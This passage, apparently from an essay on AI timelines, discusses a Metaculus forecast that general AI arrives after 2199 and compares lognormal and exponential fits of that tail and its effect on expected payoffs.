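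Forecasters on Metaculus seem to believe in a long tail of late arrival dates. In August 2025, they gave a 1.4 percent chance that the first general AI system would arrive after 2199, though some of them may have meant that it would never arrive. A lognormal curve fitted to their median and quartiles gives 1.3 percent, while an exponential curve with the same median gives less than one in ten million. If useful ideas kept coming at 0.1 a year until 2200, that 1.4 percent alone would add more than 0.2 to the expected number of payoffs, but at most 1.4 percentage points to the chance of at least one.
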